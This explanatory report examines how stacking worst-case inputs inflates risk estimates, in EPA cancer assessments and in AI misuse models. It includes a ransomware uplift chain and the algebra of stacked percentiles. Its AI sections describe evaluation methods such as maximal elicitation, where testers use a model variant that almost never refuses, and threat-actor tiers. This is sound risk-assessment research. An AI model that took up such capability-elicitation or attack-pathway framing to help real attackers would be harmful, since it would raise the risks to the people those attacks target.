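# Compounded conservatism: stacking worst-case assumptions in environmental and AI misuse risk assessment

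## What does it mean to stack worst-case assumptions?

Compounded conservatism is the extra caution that builds up in a risk estimate when an assessor chooses high values for several inputs at once. The idea comes from environmental risk assessment, which estimates how much harm a chemical or other hazard is likely to do. It now also applies to artificial intelligence, because developers and governments have begun to estimate how much an AI model could help someone carry out an attack.

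*The Perils of Prudence* (Nichols and Zeckhauser, 1986) shows how modest overestimates of each input can compound into a large overestimate of risk. Suppose a risk is the product of five independent factors, and an assessor sets each at twice its expected (average) value. The resulting estimate is 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 times the expected risk.

The figure of 32 assumes that the five factors are multiplied. If they were added, doubling each would only double the total. It also assumes that the factors are independent, meaning that knowing one doesn't help the assessor predict the others. Without independence, the average of the product might not equal the product of the averages, which is the baseline for the figure.

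### The chain behind a risk estimate

Many risk estimates multiply several factors because harm requires several things to happen in sequence. For a factory that releases a substance suspected of causing cancer, an assessor estimates how much the plant emits, how much of that reaches people, and the chance of cancer per unit of exposure, known as the substance's potency. Multiplying the three gives a probability of cancer.

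At each step of a risk assessment, the assessor can choose a cautious assumption, and Nichols and Zeckhauser found that regulators did so repeatedly. The assessor can assume that the plant runs at full capacity, though few plants do. They can also assume that the exposed person spends their whole life at the most polluted spot, never leaving even for work or school. To estimate potency, they can use results from the most sensitive strain of laboratory animal.

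AI misuse also involves a chain of events, but it begins with a person or group who intends harm, whom risk analysts call a threat actor. They call the steps from the actor's attempt to the resulting harm a pathway. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) uses "threat modeling" for the analysis of pathways in which an adversary is central.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine of these chains. One models ransomware groups of about ten criminals each, who break into companies with 75 to 250 employees, copy and encrypt their files, and demand payment. The model multiplies the number of groups by the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. The paper's most likely values, if the criminals make little or no use of AI, are 10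 groups, 200 attempts each, a 6.4% chance of success and about $0.8 million of damage per success, or roughly $102 million a year. That total is the baseline for measuring uplift, which is how much AI increases an attacker's chance of causing harm or the harm caused.

The 6.4% is itself the product of the success probabilities of eleven technical steps, from scanning the internet for weak targets to encrypting the victim's files. Although most of these steps are individually likely to succeed, the attempt as a whole usually fails.

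### Averages, percentiles and upper bounds

"Ten groups" is a point estimate, a single number that stands in for a range of possible values. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, the companion paper that sets out the method, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) instead ask experts for a most likely value and an interval around it. Anyone who wants a single number has to choose which part of the range to report, such as the most likely value or the upper end, and these can differ widely.

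The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) illustrated this in a 2004 staff paper responding to critics of its methods, *An Examination of EPA Risk Assessment Principles and Practices*. In its example, 97 of 100 soil samples contain 1 part per million of a pollutant, and the other three contain 50, 100 and 1,700. The median, or middle value, is 1. The 95th percentile, the value that at least 95% of the samples do not exceed, is also 1. The mean is 19.47 (the paper misplaces the decimal point and prints 1.947). The sample at 1,700 raises the mean far above the level typical of the site.

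The mean of an uncertain quantity is its expected value, the sum of each possible value weighted by its probability. Nichols and Zeckhauser give the example of a chemical whose cancer risk scientists think is 90% likely to be 1 in 100,000 and 10% likely to be 1 in 10,000. The expected risk is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10, or 1.9 in 100,000, which is nearly twice the most likely figure and about a fifth of the high one.

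An upper bound is a value that the true quantity is unlikely to exceed. Assessors often use the 95th percentile, which is 40 groups in the ransomware chain. The 95th percentile is less extreme than a strict worst case, because there is still a 5% chance that the true value is higher. People use "worst-case assumptions" for both, but the difference matters when judging how extreme an estimate is.

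A conservative assumption is one that an assessor picks because it is more likely to overstate a risk than to understate it. This is close to the definition in *The Case for "Plausible Conservatism" in Choosing and Altering Defaults*, an appendix to a 1994 National Academies report. One member of a divided committee wrote the appendix to defend the practice. Some AI researchers use the word in the opposite sense. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls most AI risk evaluations "conservatively biased" because they tend to underestimate the worst case. In this report, "conservative" always means leaning towards overstating risk.

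How much caution a high percentile adds depends on the shape of the distribution, so a reader cannot judge it from the percentile alone. The National Academies appendix considers a quantity with median X that could plausibly be ten times larger or ten times smaller. Its 90th percentile is 19X, but rare large values pull its mean up to 14X, so the 90th percentile exceeds the mean by only about a third. In the soil example, the 95th percentile is below the mean.

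### Defaults and screening

Assessors often lack data for a particular case and use a default assumption, a standard value or model kept for that purpose. A default need not be cautious. The 70-year human lifetime, for example, is an average. EPA makes a cautious assumption when it starts an assessment of hazardous air pollutants by supposing that someone breathes the air at a factory's fence for all 70 years.

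Stacking worst-case assumptions is useful in a screening assessment, a quick and deliberately cautious first look meant to set aside risks that are clearly small. If the imaginary person at the plant's fence faces a negligible risk, real neighbours almost certainly do too, and the assessor can stop. A high result is much less informative, because it may reflect a dangerous plant or only the assumptions. The assessor should then do a closer study with better data rather than treat the screening number as a finding about the plant.

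### Variability and uncertainty

A range of values can also have two causes, variability and uncertainty. Variability is a real difference between people, places or attackers. For example, one household drinks more from a contaminated well than the next, and one criminal group is more skilled than another. Uncertainty is a lack of knowledge. There was one true number of ransomware groups of the type described above, but Murray, Quarks and colleagues could only place it between 1 and 40 (their 5th and 95th percentiles) because the records are poor. EPA distinguishes the two by the effect of further research, which can reduce uncertainty but can only describe variability better.

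A high value for variability reflects a decision about whom to protect, such as the household that drinks the most, while a high value for uncertainty reflects a decision about how much room to leave for being wrong. Multiplying a high intake by the top of the range for potency gives the risk to an unusually exposed person if the substance also turns out to be as potent as the range allows. That may be worth knowing, but readers cannot tell from a single number that it contains both decisions.

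### A cautious input and a cautious result

Setting every input to its 95th percentile does not necessarily put the result at its 95th percentile, though the two are easy to confuse. The ransomware model shows the difference. The table lists the percentiles that Murray and colleagues give for the inputs and multiplies down each column. Murray and colleagues instead draw values at random from every input's range, many times over, so that high values for some inputs are combined with low values for others.

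| | Every input at its 5th percentile | Every input at its most likely value | Every input at its 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per group per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
| Chance of passing all eleven steps | 0.1% | 6.4% | 43% |
| Successful attacks per year | 0.08 | 128 | about 8,500 |

The right-hand total is about 67 times the middle one, with damage per attack left out of the stacking. Yet no single entry in the model rose by more than a factor of four. Not all of the 67 is excess caution, since most likely values tend to sit below means when a range has a long upper tail, and the middle column is therefore probably somewhat low as an estimate of the average. Still, 8,500 successful attacks a year requires every one of the inputs to come out near its top together. If they vary independently, that is far rarer than one chance in twenty. (The next section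 works out how much rarer.)

The number of cautious inputs is a poor guide to how cautious an estimate is, because one high value for an input that varies widely can outweigh half a dozen high values for inputs that hardly vary. EPA describes an exposure estimate in which the concentration of a chemical varies a thousandfold from place to place, while body-related inputs, such as the volume of air breathed, vary by about 25% either way. Setting the concentration at its mean and every other input at its 95th percentile gives a result near the mean, while setting only the concentration at its 95th percentile and the other inputs at their means gives a result near the 95th percentile.

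### Three cautious assumptions about AI misuse

Tests of AI models mostly measure capability, or what a model can do. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a workshop of 22 experts, treats capability as a source of risk and not as the risk itself, because harm also depends on who uses the model and against what defences. To estimate harm from a test score, an assessor has to make assumptions about the attacker, how well the attacker can draw out the model's abilities, and the route to harm, and each of these assumptions can be set to its worst case.

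The first worst-case assumption is a maximally resourced actor. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes attackers by six attributes: technical skill, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. It also describes a five-tier scale from the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. The second tier is one competent person with a few weeks and up to $10,000, and the fifth is the highest-priority operations of the world's most capable cyber institutions. Evaluators who assume a fifth-tier attacker recruit experts instead of novices for their tests, allow months instead of days, and let the model try many more times.

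The number of attempts alone can determine the outcome. If a model solves a task on 2% of independent attempts, an attacker has about a 10% chance of at least one success in five attempts and an 87% chance in a hundred. Because both figures describe the same model, Zhang wants evaluators to say which attacker the permitted number of attempts is meant to represent.

The next worst-case assumption is maximal elicitation. Elicitation is the prompting, tools and further training used to bring out what a model can do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes an OpenAI framework that illustrates the maximal form. Testers use the most capable settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses for safety reasons, and the best available scaffolding, which is software that lets a model use tools and work through many steps. If the company plans to release the model's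 weights, the numerical parameters that anyone could then retrain, testers may retrain the model too. The score then reflects the best performance a determined expert could extract, which can be far above what an ordinary criminal would get.

Even so, "maximal" means only the most that the testers managed to elicit. OpenAI's framework treats any one round of elicitation as a lower bound on what may emerge later, because techniques keep improving. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* likewise treats the worst behaviour found in testing as a lower bound on the worst possible behaviour. An assumption that is conservative for a typical attacker today can therefore still underestimate what the best attackers will be able to do next year.

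The last assumption is that the attack follows the easiest pathway. The assessor picks the route with the fewest obstacles, or tests only the steps where AI might help and assumes the others succeed. In the ransomware chain, the attackers must get into the network, run their code there and gain administrator rights, and the most likely values for these steps are 60%, 50% and 70%. Setting all three to 100% raises the chance of a complete attack from 6.4% to about 30%, even without any help from the model under test.

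### A total that nobody chose

There are good reasons for each of these choices. Well-funded state hacking groups exist, testers cannot know which tricks attackers will discover, and attackers have every reason to look for the easy way in. Nichols and Zeckhauser granted that the environmental choices were also individually defensible, but they objected that a series of prudent choices can produce an implausible estimate.

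EPA rejected that conclusion about its own assessments, saying that they mix high and central values and that the results stay within the plausible range. But in the same staff paper, EPA conceded that "no overall degree of protection can be explicitly stated" and that it cannot tell where in the range an estimate falls without a detailed analysis of uncertainty.

AI assessments may also be incomplete. Jackson and colleagues report the view that many current risk models amount to lower bounds, because they cover only a few of the ways harm could occur. An estimate can therefore greatly overstate the risk from the one pathway it describes while understating the total risk.

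In the ransomware example, an assessor could give separate reasons for the 40 groups, the 500 attempts, and each of the eleven steps, but no reason for a total 67 times the central figure, because nobody decided that the estimate should be that cautious.

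## How far can a product of upper bounds overshoot?

When an assessor multiplies several 95th percentiles, the chance that the true product is higher is usually much smaller than 5%. *A Note on Compounded Conservatism* (Bogen, 1994) pointed out that the difference depends on the number of inputs, how widely each one varies and which percentile the assessor chose. Discussions of the effect, which Bogen also calls "creeping safety", had mostly relied on particular numerical examples. Bogen proposed calculating it algebraically and illustrated this for lognormally distributed inputs.

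A quantity is lognormal if its logarithm follows a bell curve. Lognormal quantities are always positive and have a long upper tail, as many concentrations and doses do. The usual measure of their spread is the geometric standard deviation, the factor by which a value typically differs from the median. With a geometric standard deviation of 3, about two-thirds of values lie between a third of the median and three times the median, and the 95th percentile is about six times the median.

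### Adding on a logarithmic scale

The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, so a question about products becomes an easier one about sums. Suppose n independent lognormal inputs have log standard deviations s₁, s₂, …, sₙ. Each of these is the natural logarithm of the input's geometric standard deviation, so a geometric standard deviation of 3 gives s = 1.10. A percentile's normal score, z, is the number of standard deviations it lies above the mean of a normal distribution. The score is 0 for the median and 1.645 for the 95th percentile.

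If an assessor sets every input at score z, the logarithm of the first input is z × s₁ above its median, the logarithm of the second is z × s₂ above, and so on. The logarithm of the stacked estimate is therefore z × (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) above the logarithm of the median result.

The true product varies less than that sum suggests. When one independent input is high, another is often low, and the two partly cancel. The log standard deviation of the product is

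S = √(s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

Dividing the height of the stacked estimate by S gives the estimate's own normal score:

z′ = z × (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / S

The stacked estimate then sits at percentile Φ(z′), where Φ is the standard function that turns normal scores into percentiles.

With two or more inputs, the sum on top is always larger than S, for the same reason that the two short sides of a right-angled triangle are together longer than the long side. Short sides of 3 and 4 add up to 7, but the long side is 5. Two inputs with log standard deviations in a 3:4 ratio would raise the score from 1.645 to 2.30, which is about the 99th percentile.

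If all n inputs vary equally, the fraction is √n, whether each input varies by a few percent or a hundredfold. Multiplying three 95th percentiles then gives a z-score of 1.645 × √3, or 2.85, which is the 99.8th percentile of the product.

### How rare, and how large

Because the spread drops out, the percentile alone doesn't show how far the estimate overshoots. An estimate at the 99.8th percentile might be 10% too high or ten times too high. *Measures of Compounding Conservatism in Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Cullen, 1994) therefore compared two measures. One is the percentile that the stacked estimate reaches. The other, F, is the stacked estimate divided by the true value at the chosen percentile of the product. If the assessor stacks 95th percentiles, the divisor is the product's true 95th percentile.

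Analysts usually find that true percentile with a Monte Carlo simulation, which uses repeated random draws. Murray and colleagues used this method for the ransomware model. Lognormal inputs don't require a simulation, because F can be calculated directly as F = exp(z × (s₁ + … + sₙ − S)).

The table applies both measures to independent inputs, each with a geometric standard deviation of 3 and set at its 95th percentile. The last column compares the stack with the mean of the product.

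| Number of inputs | Percentile reached | Chance that the true value is higher | F | Multiple of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95th | 1 in 20 | 1 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 99th | 1 in 100 | 2.9 | 11 |
| 3 | 99.8th | 1 in 460 | 10 | 37 |
| 5 | 99.99th | 1 in 8,500 | 148 | 411 |

An assessor who multiplied the 95th percentiles of five inputs to estimate the 95th percentile of their product would report a figure 148 times too high. In Nichols and Zeckhauser's milder example, doubling each of five inputs overstates the expected risk 32-fold. Each doubling is equivalent to replacing the mean with the 95th percentile for an input whose geometric standard deviation is only about 1.6.

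The chance that the product of three independent inputs exceeds the stacked value, the product of their 95th percentiles, is about 1 in 460. That is some 17 times as likely as the 1 in 8,000 obtained by multiplying 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, which is only the chance that all three inputs exceed their 95th percentiles. The product can also exceed the stacked value when two inputs are very high and the third only fairly high, or when one is enormous.

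EPA's 2004 staff paper responded to critics who, according to EPA, implied that combining two 95th percentiles gives an estimate above the 99th percentile, and combining three gives one above the 99.9th. This slightly overstates the effect for equally variable lognormal inputs, where the product of two 95th percentiles falls almost exactly at the 99th percentile and it takes four to pass the 99.9th. EPA accepted the critics' reasoning for inputs with the same spread and shape, but replied that this "is rarely the case in actual situations."

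The overshoot grows with the percentile chosen. With three inputs from the table, stacking 90th percentiles reaches the product's 98.7th percentile, which is six times its true 90th. Stacking 99th percentiles gives about 25 times the true 99th, leaving about a 3 in 100,000 chance of a higher value. By the same formula, an assessor who wants the product to land on its 95th percentile should set three equally variable inputs at about their 83rd percentiles, or five at about their 77th.

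This calculation can be done only roughly for the ransomware model. Stacking the 95th percentiles of its inputs gave about 67 times as many successful attacks as using the most likely values. Suppose that the number of groups, the attempts per group and the chance of success at each of the eleven technical steps are independent and lognormal, and that the steps vary equally. The chance that the number of successful attacks exceeds the stacked estimate is then between 1 and 4 in 100,000, depending on whether each input's spread is estimated from its full range or only from its upper half. If one step instead accounted for all the variation in the overall chance of success, the figure would rise to a few in 1,000. The lognormal shape suits the technical steps poorly, because a probability cannot exceed 100%.

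Adding upper bounds overshoots much less than multiplying them. EPA's paper cites a 1997 analysis by Cogliano of adding up the upper-bound cancer risks from several chemicals. The total becomes more and more improbable as the number of chemicals grows, but by EPA's account it is probably only two or three times as high as a proper upper bound on the combined risk. So an estimate can be at a very extreme percentile and still be roughly the right size.

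### When one input dominates

Compounding is weak when one input varies far more than the rest. For three independent inputs with log standard deviations of 2.3, 0.3 and 0.3 (geometric standard deviations of about 10, 1.35 and 1.35), S is 2.34, barely more than the 2.3 of the widest input. Multiplying the three 95th percentiles gives only about the 98th percentile of the product, and F is about 2.5.

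If the three inputs shared the same total of 2.9 equally, the stacked estimate would still be 118 times the median result, but it would be at the 99.8th percentile, with an F of 7.5. The product reaches such a high value less often when the inputs are equally wide, because all three have to be fairly high together, whereas a single wide input can produce most of the increase alone.

Real assessments seldom set every input at the same percentile. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* notes that European Food Safety Authority calculations with fixed inputs are usually designed to be conservative overall, but not all of their assumptions are conservative. The formula can handle such mixtures if each input has its own score, so that z′ = (z₁s₁ + … + zₙsₙ) / S. If three inputs each have a geometric standard deviation of 3, setting one at its 95th percentile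 and two at their medians puts the product at only its 83rd percentile. Setting two at their 95th percentiles and one at its median puts the product at its 97th.

This favours a recipe in EPA's 1992 exposure guidelines. If analysts have no exposure data or simulation, the guidelines suggest setting "one or more of the most sensitive variables" at or near the maximum and leaving the others at their means. The aim is an estimate between the 90th percentile and the highest exposure in the population. With one of the three equal inputs at its 95th percentile and the other two at their means, the product is at the 94th percentile. If one input dominates, setting it at its 95th percentile and the others at their means puts the product just over the 95th. The recipe works less well if the assessor raises a second input. With two of the three equal inputs at their 95th percentiles and the third at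 its mean, the product is almost at the 99th.

EPA's exposure example does the opposite, setting concentration, the input that varies most, at its mean and the body-related inputs at high values. Superfund, EPA's programme for cleaning up contaminated sites, typically combines inputs in roughly this way. EPA is right that the result stays near the mean. If we take each of EPA's ranges to run from the 5th to the 95th percentile, setting two body-related inputs at their 95th percentiles gives an estimate about 1.5 times the mean. However, the mean of such a skewed distribution is at about the 85th percentile, so this estimate is at about the 90th. An estimate "near the mean" can therefore still be higher than the risk to most people.

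Actual risk models are more complicated than a product of lognormals. Cullen took five published simulations and compared their stacked point estimates with their simulated distributions. Conservatism compounded dramatically in some cases and less notably in others, as one would expect from the algebra if the inputs differ in spread. The 1994 National Academies appendix lists a forthcoming paper by Cullen, apparently this one, among the evidence that exposure, potency and risk estimates are "not markedly conservative", but the mixed results don't support so strong a claim.

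### Inputs that rise and fall together

These results all assume the inputs are independent. If two inputs tend to be high together, a high value of one is less often offset by a low value of the other, so the true product varies more and the stacked estimate is less extreme. For lognormal inputs, the correlation between the logarithms measures this tendency, from 0 (no link) to 1 (a perfect link). Each pair of inputs with correlation ρ adds 2ρ × s₁ × s₂ to the square of S.

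If three inputs each have a geometric standard deviation of 3 and every pair has a correlation of 0.5, the product of their 95th percentiles is at the 97.8th percentile of the result, and F falls from 10 to 2.7. If the inputs are perfectly correlated, S equals the sum of the log standard deviations, so the product stays at the 95th percentile and F is 1.

Multiplying high values gives the correct high value for the product only when the inputs are almost perfectly correlated. *Expected value and uncertainty without full Monte Carlo simulations* (Grilo, 2024) shows this with a worked example. Suppose that each of three independent lognormal inputs has a 95th percentile 100 times its 5th. Multiplying the three high values and the three low values gives results that differ by a factor of 1,000,000, but the product's true 95th percentile is only 100 to the power √3, or about 2,910, times its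 5th. Multiplying the low values gives a result that is too low, just as multiplying the high values gives one that is too high, so an assessor who reports the two results as a range exaggerates the uncertainty at each end.

Inputs can also be negatively correlated, so that a high value of one tends to accompany a low value of another. Cancellation is then stronger and the stacked estimate more extreme. For two inputs from the table, a correlation of −0.5 would move the stacked estimate from the 99th percentile to the 99.95th and raise F from 2.9 to 6.1.

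These differences are large enough that EPA, in its 1997 principles for Monte Carlo analysis, told analysts to discuss and account for any moderate or strong dependence between inputs. The same issue arises in assessing AI misuse, because attackers' skill and money may well be correlated.

Toxicologists face a version of this problem when they set safe doses by dividing a dose measured in animals by several fixed safety factors, such as one for the difference between animals and people and another for differences among people. The statistician Roger Cooke argued in 2010 that anyone who multiplies fixed factors implicitly treats the underlying ratios as completely dependent. But most people would split the problem into steps because they think the steps are more or less independent. A study for the UK's Food Standards Agency, *Interpretation of Margins of Exposure for Genotoxic Carcinogens*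 (2013), accepts Cooke's mathematics, given his assumptions, but does not fully accept his conclusion, on the grounds that assessors choose round numbers such as 10 or 3 and want a dose that is safe enough rather than only just safe. That is a fair defence, but it implies that nobody can say how safe the resulting dose is.

The study also shows that a stack guarantees little if the assessor assumes nothing about dependence. A product can exceed the product of two bounds only if at least one input exceeds its own bound, and the chance of that is at most the sum of each input's chance of doing so. Two 95th percentiles therefore guarantee only a 90th percentile, and three guarantee only an 85th, so a stack can in principle be less cautious than its inputs. This cannot happen with lognormal inputs whose logarithms are linked only by ordinary correlations, because S is then never larger than the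 plain sum. It requires distributions with a more unusual shape, which one of EPA's own examples has.

### Measuring against the mean

A decision-maker who regards overestimates and underestimates as equally bad should care about the expected value, not about any percentile. The National Research Council's *Science and Judgment in Risk Assessment* (1994), the report that contains the National Academies appendix, similarly distinguishes the "level" of conservatism, which is the estimate's percentile, from the "amount", which is the difference between the estimate and the mean. With lognormal inputs, an estimate can be conservative in level but not in amount, because it can lie above the median and still be below the mean.

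For one lognormal input, the 95th percentile is exp(1.645s) times the median, and the mean is exp(s²/2) times the median. The 95th percentile grows faster than the mean at small spreads, but the mean eventually catches up because its exponent depends on the square of s, as rare, very large values contribute more to the average. The ratio of the 95th percentile to the mean is greatest when s is 1.645, a geometric standard deviation of about 5.2. At that spread, according to the National Research Council's figures, the 95th percentile is 14.97 times the median and the mean is 3.87 times the median, a ratio of about 3.9. The two are equal when s is 3.29, a geometric standard deviation of about 27, and the 95th percentile is below the mean at larger spreads.

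If the inputs are independent, the mean of the product is the product of the means, so the ratios multiply too. The last column of the table shows the result for three inputs of equal spread.

| Geometric standard deviation of each input | Percentile at which each input's mean sits | 95th percentile ÷ mean, one input | Stacked estimate ÷ mean, three inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 60th | 2.0 | 8 |
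| 3 | 71st | 3.3 | 37 |
| 5.2 | 79th | 3.9 | 58 |
| 12 | 89th | 2.7 | 19 |
| 27 | 95th | 1.0 | 1 |
| 55 | 98th | 0.24 | 0.014 |

In every row, the stacked estimate is at the 99.8th percentile of the product, but it is 58 times the mean in the third row and about a seventieth of the mean in the last. Someone who looked only at the percentile would call both estimates extremely cautious.

Positive correlation between inputs widens the distribution of the product, which brings the mean closer to the stack even at moderate spreads. Three independent inputs with a geometric standard deviation of 3 give a stack 37 times the mean. With a correlation of 0.5 between each pair, the stack is 6 times the mean. With perfect correlation, the product has a geometric standard deviation of 27 (3 × 3 × 3), and the stack almost exactly equals the mean.

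The National Academies appendix uses this property of the mean to answer critics who complained of "cascading conservatism". A footnote argues that if the 95th percentile of each input is close to or below the mean, then "the more steps in the cascade the less conservative the output becomes" relative to the mean. The author thought this seriously undermined the critics' case. The algebra is right for inputs whose 95th percentiles fall below their means, but such inputs must have a very wide spread. A lognormal input whose 95th percentile equals its mean has a geometric standard deviation of 27, which puts its 95th percentile about 50,000 times above its 5th.

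Few inputs are that uncertain. The National Research Council suggests a geometric standard deviation of 10 for a poorly known quantity, such as a factory's emissions when they are estimated from standard emission factors instead of tests. The 95th percentile of such an input is still about three times its mean, so each one added to the stack makes the estimate more conservative. The choice between rival models of how a chemical causes cancer can change a risk estimate by a factor of 1,000 or more. Published estimates of the potency of the artificial sweetener saccharin differed by a factor of ten billion, but the council points out that the range is that wide only if it includes models with no biological plausibility.

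The footnote's argument is stronger when one input is extremely uncertain, because that input can offset much of the exaggeration from the others. Multiplying the upper bounds of three inputs, each with a geometric standard deviation of 3, overstates the mean 37-fold, but adding a fourth with a geometric standard deviation of 55 would reduce this to about 9-fold.

The same effect can matter in a single estimate, without any stacking. The National Research Council considers a risk of 1 in 100,000 that is uncertain by a factor of 100 in either direction. The average risk is about 1 in 2,000, or 50 times the central figure, although people tend to assume that the two errors balance. If the factor of 100 marks the 5th and 95th percentiles, the upper bound is 1 in 1,000, only twice the average.

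However, a mean that depends so heavily on rare values is hard to estimate. At a geometric standard deviation of 55, the mean is higher than about 98% of the possible values, so it depends almost entirely on the upper tail, where assessors usually have the least data. According to the report, apparently minor deviations in the extreme tails of a distribution can greatly affect a risk assessment.

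Replacing a 95th percentile with a mean need not make an estimate less conservative. EPA showed this with 100 soil samples, 97 at 1 part per million and the others at 50, 100 and 1,700. The example does not assume a lognormal distribution. The mean is 19.47 parts per million, more than 19 times the 95th percentile of 1. EPA misprinted the mean, which makes it look only about twice the 95th percentile.

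It becomes even stronger with two inputs. Suppose a risk is the product of two independent quantities that each follow the same pattern as the soil samples. The 95th percentile of each is 1, so the stacked estimate is 1 × 1 = 1. The product exceeds 1 whenever either quantity does, which happens 5.9% of the time. The stacked estimate is therefore at about the 94th percentile, slightly below the 95th percentile the assessor chose for each input. This contradicts Bogen's general statement that the percentile rises. The true 95th percentile of the product is 50 and its mean is about 379, so the stacked estimate understates the average risk by a factor of about 379.

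## Did stacked assumptions make environmental risk estimates implausible?

Arithmetic can show how far combining upper bounds could overstate risk, but not whether regulators' estimates did so. The evidence, mostly about US cancer estimates from the 1980s and 1990s, differs between exposure and potency. Standard exposure inputs usually produced estimates near the high percentile that EPA was aiming for, but occasionally far above it. For potency, the choice of model could change an estimate by a factor of thousands, and scientists could not tell which model was right.

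The complaint was common. *Conservatism & Uncertainty in Risk Assessment* (1992), a paper by the Massachusetts Department of Environmental Protection, lists "compounding conservativeness" among the criticisms of risk assessment across the country.

### From factory emissions to cancer risk

Nichols and Zeckhauser described how EPA built up a cancer estimate in the mid-1980s, beginning with emissions. EPA assumed that plants ran at full capacity and sometimes used emission figures that predated cleaner technology. It also assumed that factories would use new dyes for 40 years, more than three times a dye's average economic life. Such errors tended to be largest early on, when data were weakest. In the late 1970s, EPA gave high priority to regulating emissions of benzene, a carcinogen, from plants that make the industrial chemical maleic anhydride. It set that priority using emission estimates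 about five times as high as its final estimates.

EPA next estimated how much benzene people breathed. It modelled how the gas spreads using weather data from Pittsburgh, where conditions often produce high concentrations at ground level. The industry repeated the calculation with local weather for each plant, and its results suggested that EPA's figures were more than 50% too high on average. EPA also assumed that the most exposed person spent their entire life outdoors at the most polluted spot.

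In 2004, EPA still assumed that a person spends a lifetime outdoors near the plant, and it defended that assumption. The Clean Air Act requires EPA to consider the individual most exposed to hazardous air pollutants when it makes certain decisions, so the estimate was not meant to describe a typical neighbour. If the screening result looked worrying, EPA replaced other assumptions with better data, such as the actual location of nearby homes, but it kept this one because it trusted the data on people's movements less. EPA argued that someone who moves house may move near a similar plant, and that for many pollutants the long-term average concentration indoors is about the same as outdoors.

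Nichols and Zeckhauser cited studies suggesting that indoor air improves less than outdoor air when emissions fall. If EPA's later evidence is right, assuming that people spend their whole lives outdoors exaggerates the risk from those pollutants only slightly. Assuming that they stay in one place for 70 years is harder to defend, and EPA accepted that probably nobody matches the worst case on every input.

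The largest differences come at the last step, estimating potency. A risk of 1 in 10,000 would not show up in a test on a few hundred animals, so researchers give the animals high doses and assessors infer the risk at much lower ones. EPA usually assumed that even one molecule of a carcinogen could cause cancer and that risk falls in proportion to dose. At a thousandth of the dose, this linear model gives a thousandth of the risk, while a model in which risk is proportional to the square of the dose gives a millionth. Linear estimates were often hundreds or thousands of times higher than estimates from other models fitted to the same data.

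When EPA had data for several doses, it also chose the steepest linear slope consistent with the data at the 95% confidence level, instead of the best-fitting one. That usually doubled or tripled the estimate, and occasionally raised it by several factors of ten.

Assessors also have to convert animal doses into human ones, either by body weight or by surface area. Surface area rises roughly with the two-thirds power of weight, so the two methods differ by a factor of about the cube root of the weight ratio. A 70 kg person weighs about 2,300 times as much as a 30 g mouse, which makes the factor about 13, the figure Nichols and Zeckhauser give for mouse data. For rats it is about six. EPA used surface area, which gives the higher human risk, although tests of the same carcinogens in several species gave little reason to prefer either method.

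Finally, EPA used results from the most sensitive animals and counted benign tumours along with malignant ones. Nichols and Zeckhauser noticed that because EPA picked the highest result, testing a chemical in more species tended to raise its estimated risk even if the chemical was no more dangerous.

EPA conceded in 2004 that assessors from the 1970s through the 1990s had frequently picked the most sensitive animals, explaining that they had very little information about which animal best predicted effects in people. By 2003, EPA's draft cancer guidelines preferred human data, followed by data from the species that respond most like people. EPA had also stopped using some results, such as kidney tumours that depend on a protein unique to male rats. It had a biological reason for counting benign liver tumours, which can turn malignant in both rodents and humans.

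### Perchloroethylene and the 35,000-fold range

Nichols and Zeckhauser report an analysis of perchloroethylene, a dry-cleaning fluid, in which experts considered two options for each of three decisions in estimating its potency. The lowest estimate came from a nonlinear model, scaling by weight, and a study of rats. The highest, 35,000 times the lowest, came from a linear model, scaling by surface area, and a study of mice. EPA's standard procedure would have taken the cautious option each time and produced the highest estimate.

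If we use the mouse figure, surface-area scaling accounts for a factor of about 13, so the choices of model and species must together account for the remaining factor of about 2,700.

However, 35,000 measures how much the candidate estimates differed, not how wrong the highest one was. Nichols and Zeckhauser themselves said that nobody could tell which set of assumptions was best. If all eight combinations were equally likely, the highest estimate could be at most eight times the expected risk, because it would contribute an eighth of its value to the average. It could be a hundred times the expected risk only if its probability were 1% or less. So whether EPA's estimate was implausible depends mainly on the biological question of how likely the linear model is to be right.

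Assessors could also disagree widely while using the same model and data. For benzene, EPA's cancer group relied on studies of workers who had breathed high doses. Two other EPA analysts thought the group had underestimated those doses and counted some deaths wrongly, and that its risk estimate was four times too high. A physician working for the industry put the error at a factor of ten.

### Testing the Superfund estimates

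Superfund allows a more direct test because EPA stated how cautious it meant to be. It wanted the cancer risk after a cleanup to be between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million, and no more than 5–10% of the potentially exposed population to face a risk above the goal. Burmaster and Harris (1993) judged the programme by those goals in *The Magnitude of Compounding Conservatisms in Superfund Risk Assessments*.

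The online abstract of their article gives the upper end of the range as 10⁻¹, or 1 in 10, evidently a misprint for 10⁻⁴, or 1 in 10,000. Hembra (1993) confirms in *Risk Assessment Process and Issues*, testimony from Congress's audit office, that EPA generally cleaned up sites with a cancer risk above that level.

EPA told assessors to estimate a "reasonable maximum exposure", meaning the highest exposure they could reasonably expect at a site. Burmaster and Harris argued that EPA's guidance compounded conservative assumptions, producing estimates above this target. If so, cleanups would protect people far more than EPA had decided was necessary.

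Whether the guidance overshot depends partly on how one interprets its target. EPA's 2004 paper places the high end of exposure anywhere between the 90th and 99.9th percentiles. Combining three equally variable inputs, each set at its 95th percentile, gives an estimate that falls within this wide range, even though it can be ten times the true 95th percentile of exposure.

To support its reply that it mixed high and central values, EPA listed the percentiles of some common defaults:

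| Default assumption | Percentile, according to EPA |
|---|---|
| Drinking 2 litres of water a day | About the 90th |
| A child swallowing 200 milligrams of soil a day | About the 65th |
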